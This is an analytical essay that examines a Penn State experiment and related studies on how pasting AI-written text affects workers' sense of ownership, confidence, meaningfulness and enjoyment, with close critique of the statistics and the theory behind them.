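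Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in action was due to ownership. The method combines an estimate of how much AI authorship lowered ownership with an estimate of how much more likely people were to act if they felt more ownership, comparing people whose goals had the same kind of author. Ownership accounted for an estimated 32% of the total effect. Its contribution could be much smaller, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect through ownership ran from 0.02 to 0.81, and 0 would mean that ownership contributed nothing.

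Participants rated their ownership before they could act on their goals, so their later actions can't have caused the ratings. But the experiment randomized only who wrote the goals, not how much ownership each person felt. A goal that suited someone's life might have both felt more like their own and been easier to act on. The AI group agreed less strongly that their goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 against 6.30), so poor fit could explain some of the link between ownership and action. Some people who wrote their own goals may also have chosen things they were already doing. The experiment is good evidence that having AI write the goals led to less reported action, but weaker evidence that lower ownership was the reason.

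A personal goal is also very different from a message about holidays. A goal describes who a person wants to become, and it is useful only if that person acts on it. Carmen's message serves its purpose once the staff have read it. Chi and colleagues make the same distinction, and think the harm from feeling little ownership of an email is mostly social. Some office documents are more like goals, such as a project plan Carmen has to carry out herself or a proposal she has to defend in a meeting. Low ownership could plausibly do more harm there, but the experiment with Ruth, Owen and Carmen measured only how people felt, not how well they looked after their work later.

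### The second text

Everyone wrote the second text alone, so there is little reason to expect the passive group's ownership to have stayed low. Carmen, like Ruth, controlled what her second message said, knew it well and had put her own effort into it. Confidence, by contrast, can carry over from one message to the next because it is about Carmen herself. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the AI group still reported low ownership after two weeks, but they were rating the same AI-written goals.

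Using AI for one text could still affect how much Carmen feels she owns the next. A few people in the postcard study credited the AI with a share of the postcard they had written alone. Draxler and colleagues suspected that these people had reused phrases from the AI postcards or answered carelessly. Carmen might likewise borrow the opening of the message she had just pasted. But the contrast with a text she had no part in might instead make her feel more attached to her own than if she had written both.

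## Self-efficacy: confidence in working without AI

After the first task, people in Carmen's group were nearly 10% less confident in their ability to do such work without AI than people in Ruth's group. They were still less confident after everyone had written a second text alone. This is harder to explain than the low ownership ratings, because Carmen hadn't failed at anything and had learned nothing new about how well she writes from pasting in a message.

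### Bandura's theory

The idea of self-efficacy comes from research on psychotherapy. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) wanted to explain why very different treatments could all help people with phobias. He proposed that the treatments all worked by strengthening people's conviction that they could do what a situation required.

This conviction differs from a belief about results. Carmen may be sure that a clear message would stop staff from asking about the new holiday rules, but doubt that she can write one. Only the doubt about her writing concerns self-efficacy. Bandura expected such doubts to affect whether people attempt a task, how much effort they make and how soon they give up. He thought that people need the skill and a reason to use it as well as confidence.

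He named four sources of self-efficacy:

- *Performance accomplishments* are a person's own successes and failures at the task. Successes raise confidence and repeated failures lower it, especially if they come early.
- *Vicarious experience* means watching other people do it.
- *Verbal persuasion* means hearing from others that one can do it.
- *Emotional arousal* matters because people take tension or a racing heart as a sign that they aren't coping.

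Bandura considered a person's own successes the strongest source of self-efficacy, because they are direct evidence of what that person can do. In the phobia studies he reviewed, people who approached the thing they feared improved much more than people who only imagined approaching it. Applying the theory to Carmen takes some extrapolation, because office writing is very different from facing a phobia.

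Success builds less confidence when people credit it to something other than their own skill, such as luck or "special external aids". An AI tool that writes the whole message is an extreme example of such an aid. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) applies this to students who have AI write their emails. When a student gets a warm, prompt reply, they learn that the system writes good emails. They may become better at getting good messages from it without improving at writing their own.

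In the treatments Bandura favoured, therapists gave a lot of help at first, for instance by doing the feared activity with the client. They then withdrew the help and had the client practise alone. Carmen's second task resembles that last stage, so writing a decent message should have raised her confidence somewhat. But Bandura's clients had taken part in the activity from the start, whereas Carmen had left the writing to the AI.

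The theory explains why pasting would fail to raise Carmen's confidence. It doesn't directly explain why pasting would lower it.

### Confidence with AI, confidence without it, and skill

Someone who has driven with satellite navigation for ten years may be sure they can find any address with it but doubt they could find one without it. They may be right, or they may know the city perfectly well, and the only way to find out is to drive with the device switched off.

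Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool *cognitive offloading*, and satellite navigation is one of the standard examples in PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*. For both satellite navigation and AI writing tools, we can ask how confident people are with the tool, how confident they are without it, and how well they would do without it. Penn State reports only how confident people were without AI, so the finding is about what they believed they could do. Carmen's group may have written second messages just as good as those of Ruth's group.

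### Why an earlier experiment found a rise

An experiment on similar work in early 2023 seemed to find the opposite. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 444 professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, with bonus payments for good work. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. They could use it on the second task, and 81% did.

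In this treated group, 68% said they submitted ChatGPT's first output without editing it. Yet self-efficacy rose by 0.20 standard deviations compared with the other half. The standard deviation was about 2.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10, so the rise was about 0.4 points. The p-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

A later version of the paper covers 453 people and revises some of this. Noy and Zhang now report that 33% submitted the first output unedited and another 53% said they had edited it. The change is smaller than it looks, because most of the editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. More than half of those who edited were active for two minutes or less after pasting. Self-efficacy rose by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.39, so the true effect could be zero. The working paper's abstract listed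 higher self-efficacy among the results, but the later abstract omits it.

Even if the rise was real, it is compatible with the Penn State result. Noy and Zhang asked how skilled or effective people had felt while doing the task, whereas the Penn State study asked how confident they were in working without AI. Suppose Carmen used a powerful tool and pasted in a good message after a minute. That could reasonably raise her rating of how effective she felt to 8 out of 10, while lowering her confidence in writing such a message without AI to 5.

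The studies' circumstances also differed. About two thirds of the treated participants in 2023 had never used ChatGPT, and many wrote that they enjoyed discovering it. They could also choose whether to use it, whereas the researchers in the later study told Carmen's group to paste. Repeating the 2023 experiment today with the same question might well show no rise, because the tools are now familiar.

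The wording of the question can't explain everything. In their experiment on thinking first or asking AI first, Qin and colleagues also asked about the task people had just finished, and those who had AI from the start were less confident. Both groups could use AI, however, so the experiment tested the effect of when people got it.

A newer pilot study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), points the same way as Noy and Zhang's but is far too small to provide much evidence. Average confidence was 82.2 among four people with full AI help and 61.8 among those who wrote without AI. Only two people wrote without AI, so one unconfident writer could account for most of the gap.

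### Comparison with a better text

Carmen's group was less confident, possibly because they had just watched AI produce a good message in seconds. When Carmen asks herself how well she could write one, she may compare herself with the AI. Yidan Yin, one of the study's authors, suggests something similar in the Penn State release, saying that workers see "firsthand that AI can perform a task effectively".

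Comparing one's own writing with ChatGPT's would have been unflattering even in 2023. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, experienced professionals graded texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT. On the second task, the group without ChatGPT averaged 3.80 out of 7, and the group that could use it averaged 4.53. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its unedited output.

Bandura's account of vicarious experience gives a reason why watching AI would not encourage Carmen. People with phobias gained more from watching someone struggle and then succeed than from watching an expert succeed easily. They also gained more from watching people who resembled them. An AI tool writes easily and is very unlike Carmen, so its success is poor evidence that she could do the same.

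The results from Owen's group are a problem for this explanation. Owen wrote his own draft and then saw what AI made of it, so he could compare his work with AI's more directly than Carmen could. Yet his group's confidence did not differ meaningfully from that of Ruth's group. Perhaps people in Owen's group saw the improved text as partly their own achievement, so it didn't make them feel inferior. Researchers could test whether comparison alone lowers confidence by having people write a message alone and then showing half of them an AI version of it. If confidence fell in that half, comparison alone would be enough to lower it.

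### Lost practice and the missing first rating

Owen's results fit better with an explanation based on practice. He and Ruth both wrote something in the first task and could see that they had managed it. Carmen missed this experience, which Bandura called a performance accomplishment and considered the strongest source of confidence.

If writing a message raises confidence, "decline" may be the wrong word, because Ruth's group could have gained confidence while Carmen's stayed the same. The questionnaire after the first task would show the same gap if Carmen's group had lost confidence instead. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

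| What happened | Both groups before | Ruth's group after task one | Carmen's group after task one | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's group gained confidence | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9% lower |
| Carmen's group lost confidence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.55 | 9% lower |

A rating before the first task would distinguish the two cases, but the release doesn't mention one. Noy and Zhang had a rating of this kind because all their participants did the first task before anyone was offered ChatGPT. The two groups started at 6.89 and 6.90 out of 10. Bandura complained that researchers often measured expectations only once, and he advised measuring them at each important point in a process of change.

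The second task doesn't solve the problem, because by the end of it people in Ruth's group had written two messages and people in Carmen's group had written only one. The gap in confidence could therefore have persisted even if pasting did no lasting harm.

One extra message is unlikely to do much, though, for professionals who have probably written hundreds. Bandura thought that people learn nothing new about themselves from succeeding at an easy task. A large loss of confidence is also surprising under his theory, since he expected confidence built on repeated success to withstand occasional failure, and Carmen hadn't even failed. The participants may have been less sure of their writing than one would expect from their job titles, or the tasks may have been less familiar than the researchers intended.

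The experiment by Qin and colleagues gives some reason to suspect a real loss of confidence, because it did measure confidence beforehand. Confidence fell among people who had AI from the start and hardly changed among those who had to think first, so the difference between the groups came mostly from the first group's loss. But the experiment was small, and it didn't ask about working without AI.

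### A correct judgment

Lower confidence is a problem only if it is mistaken or does harm. Carmen may simply have become more realistic about her writing.

Because the researchers formed the groups at random, Carmen's group should have been about as capable as Ruth's when the session began. The gap in confidence could still reflect a real difference in ability if the first task changed what people could do. For example, Ruth's group might have warmed up by writing and then done slightly better on the second message. Professionals might also generally overrate their writing, and seeing the AI's text might have corrected this in Carmen's group. In that case, Ruth's group, not Carmen's, would have misjudged its ability.

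Graders who didn't know which group each text came from could compare the second messages. If they found the messages from Carmen's group as good as those from Ruth's, a difference in skill could not explain the difference in confidence. To tell whether either group was overconfident or underconfident, they would still need a standard for what the confidence ratings should be.

### How well people do once the AI is gone

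In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured how well people performed after getting help from AI. They ran three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading, with 1,222 people in total.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on the number they got right. The researchers therefore treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

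The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by group without AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by group without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

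The large gap in the first experiment is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues left out people who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

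In the second experiment, the researchers first gave everyone three easy problems and used them to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples, so both groups lost an aid before the last three problems. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24).

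The third experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. One group had AI for five questions, and then everyone answered three without it. The groups differed significantly in both solving (13 points) and skipping (7 points). This task is closer to office work than fractions are, but picking one of four answers is still much easier to hand over to AI, or to skip, than writing a message to staff.

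Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and in all three experiments the gap in skipping was about half as large as the gap in solving. So up to half of the worse performance could be due to people not trying, and the rest to people trying and getting it wrong. Participants could skip problems without penalty, whereas Carmen can't leave the holiday message unwritten just because it has become tedious. At work, people who become less persistent might instead delay a task or quickly return to the AI tool.

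### Copying answers and asking for hints

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the AI. Those who mainly got answers from it (61%) later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification (27%) solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. As with Carmen and Owen, only copying seems to have done harm.

But people chose how to use the AI, which can skew the comparison. Another 12% of the AI group, 37 people, said they had not used it at all. They solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. Both had worked without AI, so AI help can't explain the 12-point difference. The 37 may have been more determined, or better at fractions than could be seen from three easy problems. The gap between the group without access and the people who copied answers was also 12 points, and much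 of it could have the same kind of cause.

The people who copied answers also did 11 points worse on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the group without AI did about as well as before. The final problems were harder, since two of the three needed more than one step and the early ones needed only one. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, which may have made up for the extra difficulty. The people who copied may have missed that improvement without becoming any worse at fractions.

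For the same reason, the lower scores in these experiments are good evidence that having AI available led to worse unaided work than practising without it, but weaker evidence that AI damaged existing ability. Grace Liu, the first author, said in Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, published in October 2026, that she was concerned about losing "desirable difficulties", the struggle through which people build skill over time.

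Liu and colleagues measured whether people solved or skipped problems, not how confident they felt, but they suggest two reasons for giving up that could also apply to Carmen. One is that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of, which is close to Bandura's point about personal success. The other is that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more work.

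That second idea could help explain why confidence stayed low after the second message. Bandura thought that people who work hard for a success infer that they have less ability than if it had come easily. After pasting a message in a minute, Carmen may find 10 minutes of writing a struggle. She could then write a good message and still doubt her ability.

### Reliance and confidence among AI users

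The large survey in which six in ten participants said that AI "did most of the thinking" found a similar link between passive use and low confidence. Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University in England, recruited 1,923 working adults through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, according to AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence*. Participants used AI tools for tasks such as setting priorities among competing projects or interpreting ambiguous data, and could edit the results as much as they liked.

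People who accepted the AI's suggestions with few changes reported less confidence in their independent reasoning than people who made more changes. This matches the difference between Carmen's group and Owen's, in a sample about seven times as large as the Penn State experiment's.

The survey can't show that accepting suggestions lowered anyone's confidence, because Baldeo did not assign people to edit more or less. Someone who already trusts their own reasoning has more grounds to overrule the AI. Knowledge of the subject could also explain the link, since an experienced project manager will spot more faults in an AI plan and feel more confident making one without AI. Confidence in one's reasoning is also much broader than confidence in writing a particular kind of message. Bandura distinguished between narrow and general self-efficacy for this reason, and a person can doubt their press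 releases without doubting their judgment.

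## Meaningfulness: a task, a job and the word "meaningless"

Penn State warns in its release that passive use can make people "find their work meaningless". The rating behind this warning was nearly 10% lower in Carmen's group than in Ruth's. But "work" could mean the message Carmen has just pasted or the job she has held for ten years, and a lower rating would matter far more if it was about the job.

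### A meaningful task and a meaningful job

*Task meaningfulness* is how purposeful and significant one activity seems to the person doing it, while *work meaningfulness* is about the job as a whole. The two can easily differ. A nurse may find a form pointless and still think nursing is one of the most worthwhile things a person can do, while someone who considers their job useless may spend an absorbing afternoon on a chart.

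Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, studied the meaningfulness of jobs. They used surveys of workers in 30 European countries from 2005, 2010 and 2015, and scored each job on whether the worker felt it was useful and gave them the feeling of work well done. To explain the differences, they turned to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to this theory, people find work meaningful when it meets three needs:

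- *Autonomy* is having a real choice over what to do and how to do it.
- *Competence* is the sense of being able to master challenges and contribute something.
- *Relatedness* is caring about the people one works with and feeling that they care in return.

Together these accounted for about 60% of the variation in how meaningful people found their work, and were about 4.6 times as important as pay, benefits, career prospects, job insecurity and working hours combined. Relatedness mattered most. However, the same people rated both their needs and the meaning of their work, and a cheerful person may rate everything highly. The needs may therefore be responsible for less than 60% of the variation.

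The theory fits the direction of the Penn State result. Carmen had no say in the content of her message and no chance to show that she could write it, so pasting met neither her need for autonomy nor her need for competence. But Ruth, Owen and Carmen all worked alone at a screen for strangers, so the session had almost nothing to do with relatedness, which matters most of the three needs for how meaningful a job is.

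### What a rating after a short test can measure

A short experiment can change how meaningful a task seems. Nikolova and Cnossen describe a 2008 study by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec in which people did simple paid tasks, such as assembling Lego. The researchers either acknowledged the finished product or destroyed it. People were willing to do more work, and for less money, when the researchers acknowledged it.

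It is much harder to change how meaningful people find their jobs. In *Work Meaningfulness and Effort*, Cnossen and Nikolova (2024) caution that temporarily seeing a task as significant is not the same as finding one's job meaningful. They see job meaningfulness as the result of overall working conditions and measure it with the Work and Meaning Inventory, a questionnaire about a person's job.

Penn State calls its rating "work meaningfulness" but does not give the wording of the questions. If they were about the writing task, the result is about task meaningfulness. If they were about the job, the message a human resources manager had just pasted was probably fresh in her mind and affected her answer. It would be very surprising if one such message changed how she sees ten years of hiring people and settling disputes. Either way, the result is poor evidence that her job had become less meaningful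 to her.

In the second round, Carmen and Ruth both wrote the message themselves, yet people in Carmen's group still gave lower ratings for meaningfulness. If the ratings were only about the text they had just written, the difference should have mostly disappeared. Perhaps Carmen now saw this kind of writing as something a machine could do in seconds, so doing it by hand seemed rather pointless. Her view of a type of task would then have changed, which is broader than one message but still much narrower than a job.

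The effect of such a change on the job depends on what else the job involves. An HR manager who sees her role as helping people through difficult times may lose little if AI writes the holiday notices, and may gain if she spends the saved time talking to staff. A press officer who mostly writes has more to lose.

Automating tasks can also have mixed effects on a job. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, cite a study by Waardenburg of an organisation that automated simple customer service tasks. The employees spent more time giving emotional support, which made the work more meaningful to them. But they lost the easy tasks that had given them a rest, and they were less satisfied because the remaining work was so heavy. Asking them how meaningful the simple tasks had been would not have revealed either effect.

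### "Less meaningful" and "meaningless"

An invented example shows how far a 10% difference is from "meaningless". Suppose Ruth's group gave the work an average of 5.5 for meaningfulness, on the scale from 1 to 7. An average 10% lower would be

5.5 × 0.90 = 4.95

which is still well above the midpoint of 4. On a scale of agreement, 4 means that a person neither agrees nor disagrees, so people in Carmen's group would on average still agree slightly that the work was meaningful.

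The difference of 0.55 points is a slightly larger share of the distance from the bottom of the scale. The lowest possible answer is 1, so Ruth's group would be 4.5 points above the bottom, and

0.55 / 4.5 ≈ 0.12

or 12%. Carmen's group would still have 88% of the distance left.

The real averages could be lower than these. The passive group would be below the midpoint only if the manual group averaged less than about 4.4. Then even the people who wrote everything themselves would have been lukewarm about the work, and pasting would have made only a small difference to a task that already had little meaning.

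As with ownership, a minority may account for much of the difference. In the invented example, the average would still be close to 4.95 if about one person in eight gave the lowest possible rating and everyone else felt as Ruth's group did. So pasting could have made the work meaningless for a few people without the average showing it.

The university's headline, that passive use "increases feelings of work meaninglessness", is easier to defend than the sentence about people finding their work meaningless. If meaninglessness is a matter of degree, anything that makes work less meaningful also makes it more meaningless. But most readers will probably take "meaningless" to mean that no meaning was left, and the results support only "less meaningful".

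### The same slogans with two labels

Carmen put in less effort than Ruth, had no say in the content, received a text that may have been better than one she would have written herself, and knew that AI had written it. Any of these differences could have made the work seem less meaningful. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) isolated the effect of believing that AI had done the creative part.

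They surveyed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands between February and April 2025. Both groups came from panels designed to represent the national population, unlike the volunteers in the Penn State study. Participants read that many people drink too little water and that their task was to help evaluate slogans for a health campaign. They first rated how meaningful they found this task, from 1 (not meaningful at all) to 7 (extremely meaningful). The average was 4.87 in the United States and 5.09 in the Netherlands.

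All participants in the same country then saw the same three slogans, which in the US included "Don't wait, hydrate!" A randomly chosen half read that AI marketing software had created the slogans, and the other half read that a marketing professional had. Participants judged how creative and persuasive the slogans were, then rated the meaningfulness of the task again. At the end they could suggest a slogan of their own.

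The rating fell in both groups, but by 0.087 points more among people who thought the slogans came from AI. This difference is very small, about 0.07 standard deviations. It was statistically significant only with the two countries combined, and then only barely, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to almost zero. People had certainly noticed the label, because those told that AI wrote the slogans had clearly less trust in the supposed author's ability to write good ones.

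Judging the slogans affected ratings much more than the AI label did. Among Dutch participants who thought a professional had written the slogans, the rating fell by 0.47 points between the first question and the second, more than five times the effect of the label. Perhaps they had expected helping a health campaign to be more worthwhile than they found rating three rhyming slogans about water. Nikolova and colleagues could separate this drop from the effect of AI because they had a rating from before the task and a comparison group that did the same task.

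The 0.087 points are just under 2% of the average final rating, compared with a gap of nearly 10% for passive use. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from different tasks and questions, but it suggests that knowing AI was involved explains only a small part of what happened in Carmen's group. Most of the difference may be due to her having contributed nothing herself. However, the people judging slogans had never expected to write them. Carmen might have minded the AI's involvement more because it took over her own work rather than a stranger's.

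Nikolova and colleagues thought checking AI work might feel more meaningful than checking a professional's, because people might see themselves as the necessary human safeguard. On average, it did not feel more meaningful in the study. So people who increasingly review AI drafts at work may not find the reviewing more meaningful just because a machine wrote the draft. But a bad slogan about water does little harm, so someone checking a medical report might feel differently.

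### Fewer people offered a slogan

The label had a clearer effect on what people did. About 26% of all participants suggested a slogan of their own. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, and

3.4 / 25.9 ≈ 0.13

which is where the figure of 13% comes from. In a summary by the same researchers, Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the 13% appears as an "increase", but this is a slip.

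The effect came mainly from the Netherlands, where the share was about 4.5 points lower. In the United States the difference was less than one point and could easily be due to chance. The gap between the countries could also be due to chance, so one can't conclude that the Dutch are more easily discouraged than Americans.

An earlier experiment points the other way. In a study by Abel and Johnson (2025), which Nikolova and colleagues discuss, people read a short story that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a human author. They could then type out text to read the ending. Among those who chose to do so, people who thought ChatGPT had written the story typed about 19% more words. But the people who chose to continue may have differed between the two groups. Typing out a text also takes persistence rather than ideas, so an AI label might discourage people from offering their own ideas without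 making them lazier in general.

Someone who has just seen AI produce three slogans may reasonably wonder whether anyone needs a fourth. Carmen may have had the same thought when she had to write her second message by hand, which would help explain why her group's ratings stayed low. This is a guess, because the slogan study didn't ask people why they held back.

In the Brookings article, the three researchers point out that nobody in the study worked directly with an AI system, and that the results do not show that AI will make work as a whole less meaningful.

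### When AI takes the creative part

Zhang and Amos (2026), whose study Nikolova and colleagues summarise, compared whole ways of working. They interviewed digital artists and identified two common ways of working with AI. In *AI prompting*, the artist describes what is wanted and AI makes it. In *AI mending*, AI makes a first version and the artist corrects or refines it. They then ran three experiments with a total of 702 American respondents, who read about one of these or about an artist working without AI. In all three experiments, respondents considered the work less meaningful when AI was involved, mainly because AI seemed to leave the artist less autonomy and fewer chances to use their skills.

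Mending is close to Dina's way of working, which the Penn State experiment left out, so this is a hint that editing an AI draft may not protect meaning as well as Owen's method did. But the respondents were only imagining the work, so the experiments are better evidence of what people expect from it than of how it feels to do it. People are often wrong about how they would feel, and someone who has never mended an AI picture may not realise how much judgment it takes.

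The same applies to the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, in which 50 people watched videos of a team meeting with an AI system. The job generally seemed more meaningful to them when the AI was less competent or waited for people to take the initiative. This fits the idea that people need to feel competent and in charge. If the result held in real offices, it would be a problem for employers, who are unlikely to buy a worse system to make staff feel better. But the sample was small and the job was imagined, so it is too early to assume that it would hold.

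A conference poster from May 2026 is closer to the Penn State study because it compared doing a task with AI and doing it by hand. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that using AI reduced both perceived meaning and psychological ownership among 408 participants. It is encouraging that a separate team found an effect in the same direction with a larger sample. But the published abstract is only three sentences long, gives no effect sizes and does not specify whether people pasted AI text or worked on it, the distinction that mattered most for Carmen and Owen.

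The poster's one new result is that the losses were smaller among people who were satisfied with their jobs. One explanation is that a good job offers other sources of meaning, so a single task done by AI matters less. But researchers can't randomly assign job satisfaction. Satisfied workers may also have more interesting jobs or better managers, and either could be what protects them.

### Alienation

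Yin predicts in the Penn State release that, in the long term, employees who rely passively on AI are "going to feel very alienated from their work". In everyday speech, "alienated" means feeling distant. The word also has a longer history in writing about industry, where it covers much more than a low rating for meaningfulness.

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Karl Marx argued that capitalism estranges workers in four ways. The product of their work belongs to someone else and becomes foreign to them. The work itself is not their own, because they do it for a wage and under another person's direction. They are also cut off from their human capacity to create freely and consciously, and from other people.

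For Marx, this was a consequence of private property and wage labour, and it did not depend on how workers felt. By his account, Ruth is alienated too. She wrote every word of her message and feels that it is hers, but she wrote it for an employer who decides what happens to it. Carmen would be just as alienated if she enjoyed pasting. A questionnaire about feelings can't confirm or refute such a theory.

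The American sociologist Robert Blauner made alienation easier to measure in a survey. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he compared factory workers in printing, textiles, car making and chemicals, and divided alienation into four parts. The table lists these parts beside the Penn State ratings.

| Part of alienation | On a car assembly line | Closest rating in the Penn State study |
| --- | --- | --- |
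| Powerlessness | The line sets the pace and the method | None directly, though having little control can lower ownership |
| Meaninglessness | Workers add one part and can't see how it contributes to the whole | Work meaningfulness, in part |
| Isolation | Workers don't feel part of a community at work | None |
| Self-estrangement | The job is dull, expresses nothing of the worker and is only a way to earn money | Ownership, in part, and enjoyment |

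Even the second row is only a partial match. The meaninglessness Blauner described came from dividing a product into so many small jobs that workers lost sight of its purpose. Carmen knows what a message about holidays is for, and she submits the whole message. If it means less to her, that is more likely because she contributed so little to it.

The ratings for self-estrangement conflict. Carmen's group felt less ownership, as alienated workers would, but enjoyed the task more than Ruth's group did. The assembly-line workers Blauner studied were bored. Pasting one message may be a pleasant change from writing, but pasting forty a day could be as dull as fitting the same car part forty times an hour. Each person in the experiment pasted only one text, so the results can't show whether or when the pleasure would wear off.

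Blauner also found that alienation did not always rise with automation. Alienation was lowest among printers, who still practised a craft, and highest on car assembly lines. It fell again in the highly automated chemical plants, where workers watched over a whole process, moved around freely and were responsible for keeping it running. A person who directs several AI agents and answers for the result may have more in common with those chemical workers than with someone on an assembly line. But the chemical workers also had unusually secure jobs, so Blauner's comparison can't show that the technology alone made them less alienated.

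## Enjoyment and satisfaction: the rise with AI and the fall after it

People in Carmen's group found the first task less meaningful than people in Ruth's group did, but they enjoyed it more and were happier with the text. Both can be true because enjoyment depends mostly on how the time feels, while meaning depends more on what a person contributes and why it matters. Pasting in a message takes little time and no struggle. Similarly, taking a cable car up a mountain is more comfortable than walking and leads to the same view, but getting there probably won't mean much to the passenger.

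In the Penn State release, Yin similarly attributes the enjoyment to people doing the task well without much effort. However, the people who enjoyed pasting may not be the ones who found it less meaningful. Average enjoyment could have risen because most people were glad to save time, while average meaningfulness fell because a few felt useless.

### The activity, the result and the job

Enjoying a task and being satisfied with the outcome don't always go together. Someone may hate writing a job applicant a rejection letter and still be pleased with the letter. *Job satisfaction* covers the whole job, including pay, colleagues, managers and other tasks, so one easy message should barely affect it.

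People can also be pleased with a result without being proud of it. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), 8 of the 13 programming students who used AI said they felt less accomplished. One described the feeling as "well, I guess I got it done". Carmen could likewise think her pasted message is excellent and take no pride in it.

Researchers don't always distinguish enjoyment from satisfaction. In their 2023 experiment with ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang reported that "job satisfaction" rose by 0.40 standard deviations, or about one point on a scale from 1 to 10, but they had asked people how much they enjoyed the task. The later version of the paper gives the rise as about 0.5 standard deviations and correctly calls it enjoyment.

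That version also reports that the effects on people's feelings had "disappeared" when the researchers surveyed participants again after two weeks and two months. Nikolova and colleagues cite this as a gain in job satisfaction that was gone after two weeks. But according to the working paper, the researchers asked at two weeks about people's overall satisfaction with their real jobs. The former ChatGPT group was no more satisfied than the other group, but nobody had shown that its job satisfaction had ever risen. We therefore can't tell from the follow-up whether people would still enjoy a writing task more with ChatGPT once it was no longer new.

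It was also a weak test of whether ChatGPT makes jobs more satisfying. As Noy and Zhang report, 34% of the former ChatGPT group had used it at work in the week before the first follow-up, compared with 18% of the other group. Suppose that using it raised a person's job satisfaction by as much as 0.5 standard deviations. The two groups would then differ by only

(0.34 − 0.18) × 0.5 = 0.08

standard deviations, which a survey of about 400 people would usually miss.

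Larger studies haven't found much effect on job satisfaction either. Nikolova and colleagues cite one that found job satisfaction was generally unrelated to an occupation's exposure to AI, and a Finnish one that found no link between how much people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. Yin's warning that passive use could make people "enjoy their job less in the long-term" is a prediction, because her experiment measured enjoyment of a task rather than a job.

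### When AI makes a task less enjoyable

Most people probably don't write messages about holiday rules for pleasure, so AI may have a different effect on work that people like doing for its own sake.

Mei, Brewis and colleagues, in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, had 225 university students do a creative writing task. AI improved their performance but made the experience worse. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain. Creative work done with AI was associated with less positive feeling, more guilt, shame and disgust, and lower *intrinsic motivation*, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people can be less satisfied when they play only a passive part in the early, creative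 stages of a job.

Creativity can't be the whole explanation, because AI can make a poem more fun to write. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), participants enjoyed writing an essay and a poem more with Microsoft's Copilot than without it, but Copilot didn't make writing a personal reflection more enjoyable. Perhaps people mind AI's help most when the text is meant to express something about themselves. A poem written for a researcher may be more like an office chore than like a poem someone has wanted to write for years.

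A press officer who took the job because she loves writing may therefore not get the rise in enjoyment that Carmen's group did, and she could lose both the pleasure and the meaning she finds in her work.

### Why satisfaction fell below the manual group's

When Carmen wrote her second message without AI, she lost whatever had made the first task so pleasant. That loss alone would probably bring her enjoyment back to about Ruth's level. Penn State reports a large drop in enjoyment but does not report that it fell below the manual group's, so the loss may explain the whole drop.

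Outcome satisfaction is more puzzling. Carmen's group ended up 21% less satisfied with their messages than people who had written manually all along, even though both groups had just written one by hand. There are at least three possible reasons.

| Explanation | What it predicts for the second message | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast with an easier task | Writing feels slower and duller to Carmen than to Ruth, but her message is as good. The effect fades after a few more messages. | Give another group an easy first task without AI, and keep asking over several tasks |
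| Dislike of renewed effort | Carmen gives up sooner, and her message is shorter or worse than Ruth's. | Record working time and have graders compare the messages blind |
| A fair judgment | Carmen's message is as good as Ruth's but worse than the AI's, and she can tell. She may enjoy writing it as much as Ruth does. | Have graders compare both messages with the AI's blind |

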